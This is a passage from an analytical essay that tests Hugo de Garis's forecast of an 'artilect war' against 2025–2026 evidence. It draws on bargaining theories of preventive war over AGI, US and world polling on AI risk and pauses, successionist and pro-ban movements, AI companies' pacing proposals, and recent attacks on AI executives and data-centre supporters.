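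Fearon's argument is less reassuring about governments that misjudge the situation. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may be wrong. A government might attack because it thought a rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, even if no machine could do that. Fearon also said he had no considered view on the danger from machines that pursue aims of their own, which is the danger the Terrans care about most.

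*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. But Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three ways a preventive war might start and judge the probability low. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

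Their last point fits the theory well. A state that gets AGI first is strong for the moment but expects its rivals to catch up, so it is in A's position. It may also have better weapons than before, which makes an attack more likely to succeed. The side that already has the machine could then be the one to attack first, whereas in de Garis's story it is the side that fears the machine.

### Governments are not Terrans and Cosmists

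De Garis's two sides are ideologies with supporters in every country. The governments in the current debate mostly want the machine for themselves and fear that someone else will get it first. If one of them destroys a rival's laboratory to protect its own lead, the Terrans are no safer.

Governments should also find it easier to make a deal, because they have leaders who can sign an agreement and data centres that inspectors can visit. A Cosmist leader who promised to stop would not bind the next generation of Cosmists, who in de Garis's forecast try again after every defeat. This makes both a bargain and a victory less valuable to the Terrans, since neither would end the conflict permanently.

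Fearon's commitment problem arises because no authority above states can enforce a deal between them, but Terrans and Cosmists who live in the same country do have such an authority. Their government could limit machine intelligence, inspect laboratories and punish anyone who broke the rules. De Garis even expected a world government by the middle of the century, which would be ideally placed to do this. In one of his stories the Terrans seize that government, and in the other the Cosmists leave for an asteroid, so in both cases there is no longer an enforcer to keep the peace. Of the four ways the technology could develop, a fast rise that people foresee would strain such a government most.

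Fearon thought that few disputes are impossible to settle by compromise, because the sides can usually divide the matter in some other way or trade it for something else. The dispute over artilects may seem to be an exception, since people will either build them or not. But a ban on building machines above a certain level of intelligence, which the Terrans demand in de Garis's own draft, would be a compromise.

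### Alternatives to a first strike

Most of the alternatives are meant to reduce the expected shift in power or to help each side see what the other is doing. Verification could do both. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks observers probably can't tell from outside signs alone whether a data centre is doing permitted work, so he wants independent auditors to check AI projects against agreed standards. A state that broke the rules might lose access to advanced chips, then face sanctions, and only in extreme cases face military action. Everyone would know in advance what would trigger the use of force.

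Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful about limits on AI itself. Civilian and military AI are often nearly identical, so inspectors checking such limits would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for example by requiring them to use different hardware. This could prevent some false alarms, but it would help much less with an intelligence explosion, which could begin in an ordinary company's research department.

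*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts more weight on resilience. A country that can withstand the first shock of a rival's success has less to fear from coming second. In the worked example, resilience raises A's chances in the second period, so A has less reason to attack in the first. Resilience also has a considerable advantage over a treaty because it doesn't depend on the rival's honesty.

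Chan and colleagues recommended that countries share information about AI incidents and report early warning signs. They also wanted governments to make clear whether and how they would try to deter a rival from expanding automated AI research. Sharing information about incidents could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It wouldn't solve the commitment problem, since both sides can understand each other perfectly and still be unable to trust each other's promises.

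The United States and China have taken some first steps. After a September 2026 summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

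The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that this didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. Even a written agreement would cover how the two countries use AI in war. It wouldn't limit how quickly either could become stronger, and the fear of being overtaken creates the motive for a preventive attack.

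## Is society dividing as de Garis expected?

De Garis expected the dispute over artilects to spread far beyond governments. It would move from specialists to the public, then lead to new political parties and finally to attacks on AI companies. The first step has largely happened in the United States, where most people are uneasy about AI and politicians argue about superintelligence, but there is much less evidence of the later stages.

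### What Americans think

Survey answers depend heavily on wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five used random samples of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults and found more negative views than positive ones. In June, the Pew Research Center asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In October, Ipsos found that 17% thought AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% thought it was "extremely good". In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

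Someone can dislike today's AI without wanting to stop anyone from building godlike machines. Five other polls come closer to de Garis's question. Labow (2026) presented an AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers the same topic. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September poll that included human survival. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers a possible pause, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers superhuman AI. The table shortens most of the questions.

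| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
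| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Do you support a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger? | Favour 67%, oppose 16%, not sure 17% |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should companies develop superhuman AI, if at all? | Never, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable 64%; ambiguous 16%; as normal business or as fast as possible 16% |

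The Quinnipiac question is easy to agree with, because people who think AI will probably never kill anyone can still be "somewhat concerned" that it "could potentially" do so. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. De Garis's Terrans fear the machines themselves, so most of these respondents are more worried about a different danger. Verasight's wording also makes agreement easy, because it attributes the proposed pause to "some experts" and calls it temporary.

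Bryson Gillette's survey asked most directly whether anyone should build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it, published the results. Respondents first read a description that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", which seems fair. But they also read that many AI researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks. People who had never heard of an intelligence explosion therefore answered just after reading that one might be likely.

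The size of the majority depends on the question. In September, 68% of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). A month later, Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) that just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Only 30% of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

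Most Americans want AI companies to go slowly and under supervision. Perhaps three in ten are Terrans in de Garis's strict sense. Americans are much more evenly divided on whether creating AI is wrong in itself. A July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

### Why his audiences voted differently

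De Garis found his lecture audiences almost evenly split on whether to build artilects that might exterminate humanity. Bryson Gillette's respondents would probably have voted very differently, because the 64% who want proof of safety first could hardly say yes to a machine that might kill everyone. Even if all the others voted yes, the Cosmists would get only 36%, less than in the most Terran of de Garis's usual results. Without the votes of the ambiguous and undecided, they would get 20%.

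The survey also suggests why people who come to a lecture on artificial brains might be more favourable. Of the respondents who were happy for companies to keep developing superhuman AI, 66% were men, 39% were under 35 and 22% worked in technology. If men are half of all adults, about 21% of men and 11% of women held this view. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, which is very close to de Garis's votes. But respondents could support more than one approach, and the most popular among the same AI workers was heavy regulation.

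The survey tested what respondents knew about current AI. Among the best-informed group, 72% were against developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the least informed. But people who rated themselves as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development. A lecture audience probably contains many people who rate their own expertise highly.

Roser left out polls that anyone can join because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a random sample. De Garis's votes had the same weakness, and his listeners had also just heard him speak. The passage of time may matter too, since his artilects were a distant prospect, whereas Bryson Gillette told respondents which companies intended to build superhuman AI.

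De Garis suspected that most people would side with the Terrans once the choice became real, and the random-sample surveys roughly support this. They contradict his other claim, that an even split would make the dispute especially bitter.

### Strong opinions, weakly held

A war needs people who care enough to fight, and the percentage of people who hold a view is a poor measure of how much they care. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two made up 25% of the sample, or more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and treated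 AI as a priority.

This is hard to interpret. Some respondents may have been thinking of an extinction centuries away, or may have picked an alarming answer without really believing it. Others may think nothing can be done. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, though 64% opposed doing so under current conditions, so many people evidently expect to be overruled. De Garis thought this kind of fear would turn into panic. So far it looks more like resignation, although Jain's poll came before a run of alarming AI news in September, and opinion may have hardened since.

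Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. But voters can state this preference without giving anything up, and they may still choose a candidate for entirely different reasons.

Americans have begun to fit AI into their existing politics instead of forming the new parties de Garis expected. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

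Democrats and Republicans still agree on a good deal about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, which might leave room for a new party but could just as easily reflect ordinary distrust of politicians.

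Nearly all of this evidence is American, but de Garis predicted a worldwide division. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People who like today's AI might still oppose artilects, but there is no sign yet of a worldwide Terran majority.

### People who welcome successors

Some people hold views close to those of de Garis's Cosmists. Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wrote in announcing a 2023 talk that people should "prepare for, but not fear" the succession from humanity to AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that this succession is inevitable because no single authority or shared view governs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop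 at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

A Terran would most want to attack the first of these reasons, because an international agreement could make it false. The argument also shows at most that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Sutton responds to this second objection by suggesting that people could see such machines as their offspring and take pride in them. De Garis's Cosmists say much the same about building a higher form of being, but Sutton doesn't propose fighting for the right to do it.

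Effective accelerationism, an internet movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, includes a similar view. In a 2022 statement of its principles, two pseudonymous founders declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Many people who adopted the label seem to want faster growth and less regulation rather than the replacement of humanity. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues more explicitly that the proper aim of advanced AI is a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future.

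These views have influential supporters but are far from a mass movement. The 16% of Americans who would let companies develop superhuman AI much as they develop other products are poor evidence of one. The survey didn't ask them whether machines should replace humanity, and they may simply have wanted benefits such as a cure for cancer.

### People who want a ban

The opposing side is better organised. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. De Garis would have counted them as Terrans, but his Terrans want to rule out artilects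 for good, while the statement leaves open building superintelligence later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a harder line in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI through training without understanding what goals it will develop, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. They want an international treaty to halt the work and monitor large collections of advanced chips. They also argue that states must be willing to destroy a data centre that violates the treaty if nothing else works.

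This resembles the Terrans' first strike, because both accept the use of force to prevent something worse. But Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to use force against buildings and equipment that violate a published rule, while de Garis's Terrans seize power and kill people for being Cosmists. Under such a treaty, developers would also know in advance how to avoid an attack, which they would not in a purge.

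### The builders in between

The leaders of the big AI companies are the most powerful group, and most of them fit neither camp. They want to build extremely capable machines but insist that people must stay in control of them. De Garis's Cosmists accept that artilects might wipe out humanity, but hardly any company leader says that this would be acceptable.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days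 before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This would set a legal minimum length for part of the self-improvement loop, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, a position that a sincere Cosmist could not take.

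Terrans have good reason to be suspicious of such statements. A company can promise to stop before it loses control and then keep concluding that it hasn't reached that point. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The public is suspicious too, with 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll having little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

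Even so, this group's existence changes the dispute. De Garis imagined two sides with incompatible aims, but the companies and many of the people who want a ban now disagree mainly about how much evidence of safety is enough, who should judge it, and whether to keep building in the meantime. Those questions are bitterly disputed, but they allow for compromise. A compromise has public support, since 86% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% put innovation first.

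The middle position could still lose supporters. People who now ask for safeguards might demand a permanent ban if a laboratory lost control of a system, or if rivalry with China led the companies to drop their limits. President Trump has already opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would benefit.

### Jobs, power bills and water

Much of the opposition to AI has nothing to do with human survival. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

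Data centres provoke the most practical objections. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported from the same March poll that 65% would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Their reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). A Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found much less opposition, with 37% in favour of a new data centre in their area and 28% against. But support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29%, blackouts for 24% and job losses for 21%.

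The people in these figures want better terms for accepting AI. A company can pay for its own power supply or use less water, and a government can support workers who lose their jobs, but neither can compensate anyone for human extinction. A survey that counts all these people as "opposed to AI" would make the Terran camp look far larger than it is.

The motives can reinforce each other, however. Cancelling a data centre slows AI down whether local opponents were worried about human survival or higher electricity bills, so people who want a ban have a reason to join local campaigns. De Garis paid little attention to this kind of alliance. It could give the Terrans the numbers they need, but it would also make them rely on partners who would stop campaigning once they got a better deal.

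### Attacks and threats

De Garis expected assassinations and sabotage before the war. People have attacked AI targets and made credible threats against them, and three cases show the range of motives.

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a threat, as Wired reported. The company believed that a former member of the protest group Stop AI wanted to hurt its employees. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence, and no attack followed. The group opposes superintelligence because it expects the technology to cause human extinction.

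In April 2026, a man attacked Altman's home in San Francisco with a firebomb and then made threats at OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and named executives and investors. The attack's target and motive are very close to what de Garis described.

Earlier that month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data-centre project. Neither the councillor nor his son was hurt. The councillor said the attacker had left a note reading "No data centers". The note doesn't mention human survival, so this attack seems to belong with the local disputes over land, power and water.

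These incidents are serious, but they don't amount to the organised conflict de Garis foresaw. The known suspects appear to have acted alone. No armed movement claimed the attacks, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI, condemned the one on Altman's home. If Jain's poll is right, tens of millions of American voters think AI will probably cause human extinction, yet almost none have turned to violence.

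Altman's response also differed from de Garis's story, in which attacks force the Cosmists to "strengthen their resolve". After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that people's anxiety about AI was justified and asked everyone to de-escalate. One response is weak evidence, and a killing might have produced a much harsher one. A few people acting alone can also do great damage. But de Garis's war requires organisations that recruit, arm and plan, and lone attackers don't lead to such organisations unless others start to follow them.

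### Does an early debate make the war more likely?

De Garis expected the debate to begin decades before the war, which he placed late in the 21st century. In 2008 he wrote that the debate had already started in China and the English-speaking countries. The arguments of 2026 therefore fit his forecast, but they would also fit a future in which governments regulated AI and no war followed.

Today's public debate is only weak evidence that the artilect war is coming. Suppose someone gives the war a 5% chance. A debate like today's would be certain if the war were coming, and 90% likely if it weren't, since people usually argue about powerful technologies. Seeing the debate should then raise the estimate to only about 5.5%.

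The formation of large, armed organisations to stop or defend the building of superintelligence would be much stronger evidence of a coming war. If such organisations were ten times as likely to form on the way to a war as otherwise, their appearance should raise the same person's estimate from 5% to about 34%. These probabilities are only illustrations, but they show why the number of worried people is a poor guide to the chance of war. It would be more useful to watch whether those who want a ban give up on elections and treaties, and whether the builders refuse to obey a lawful limit.
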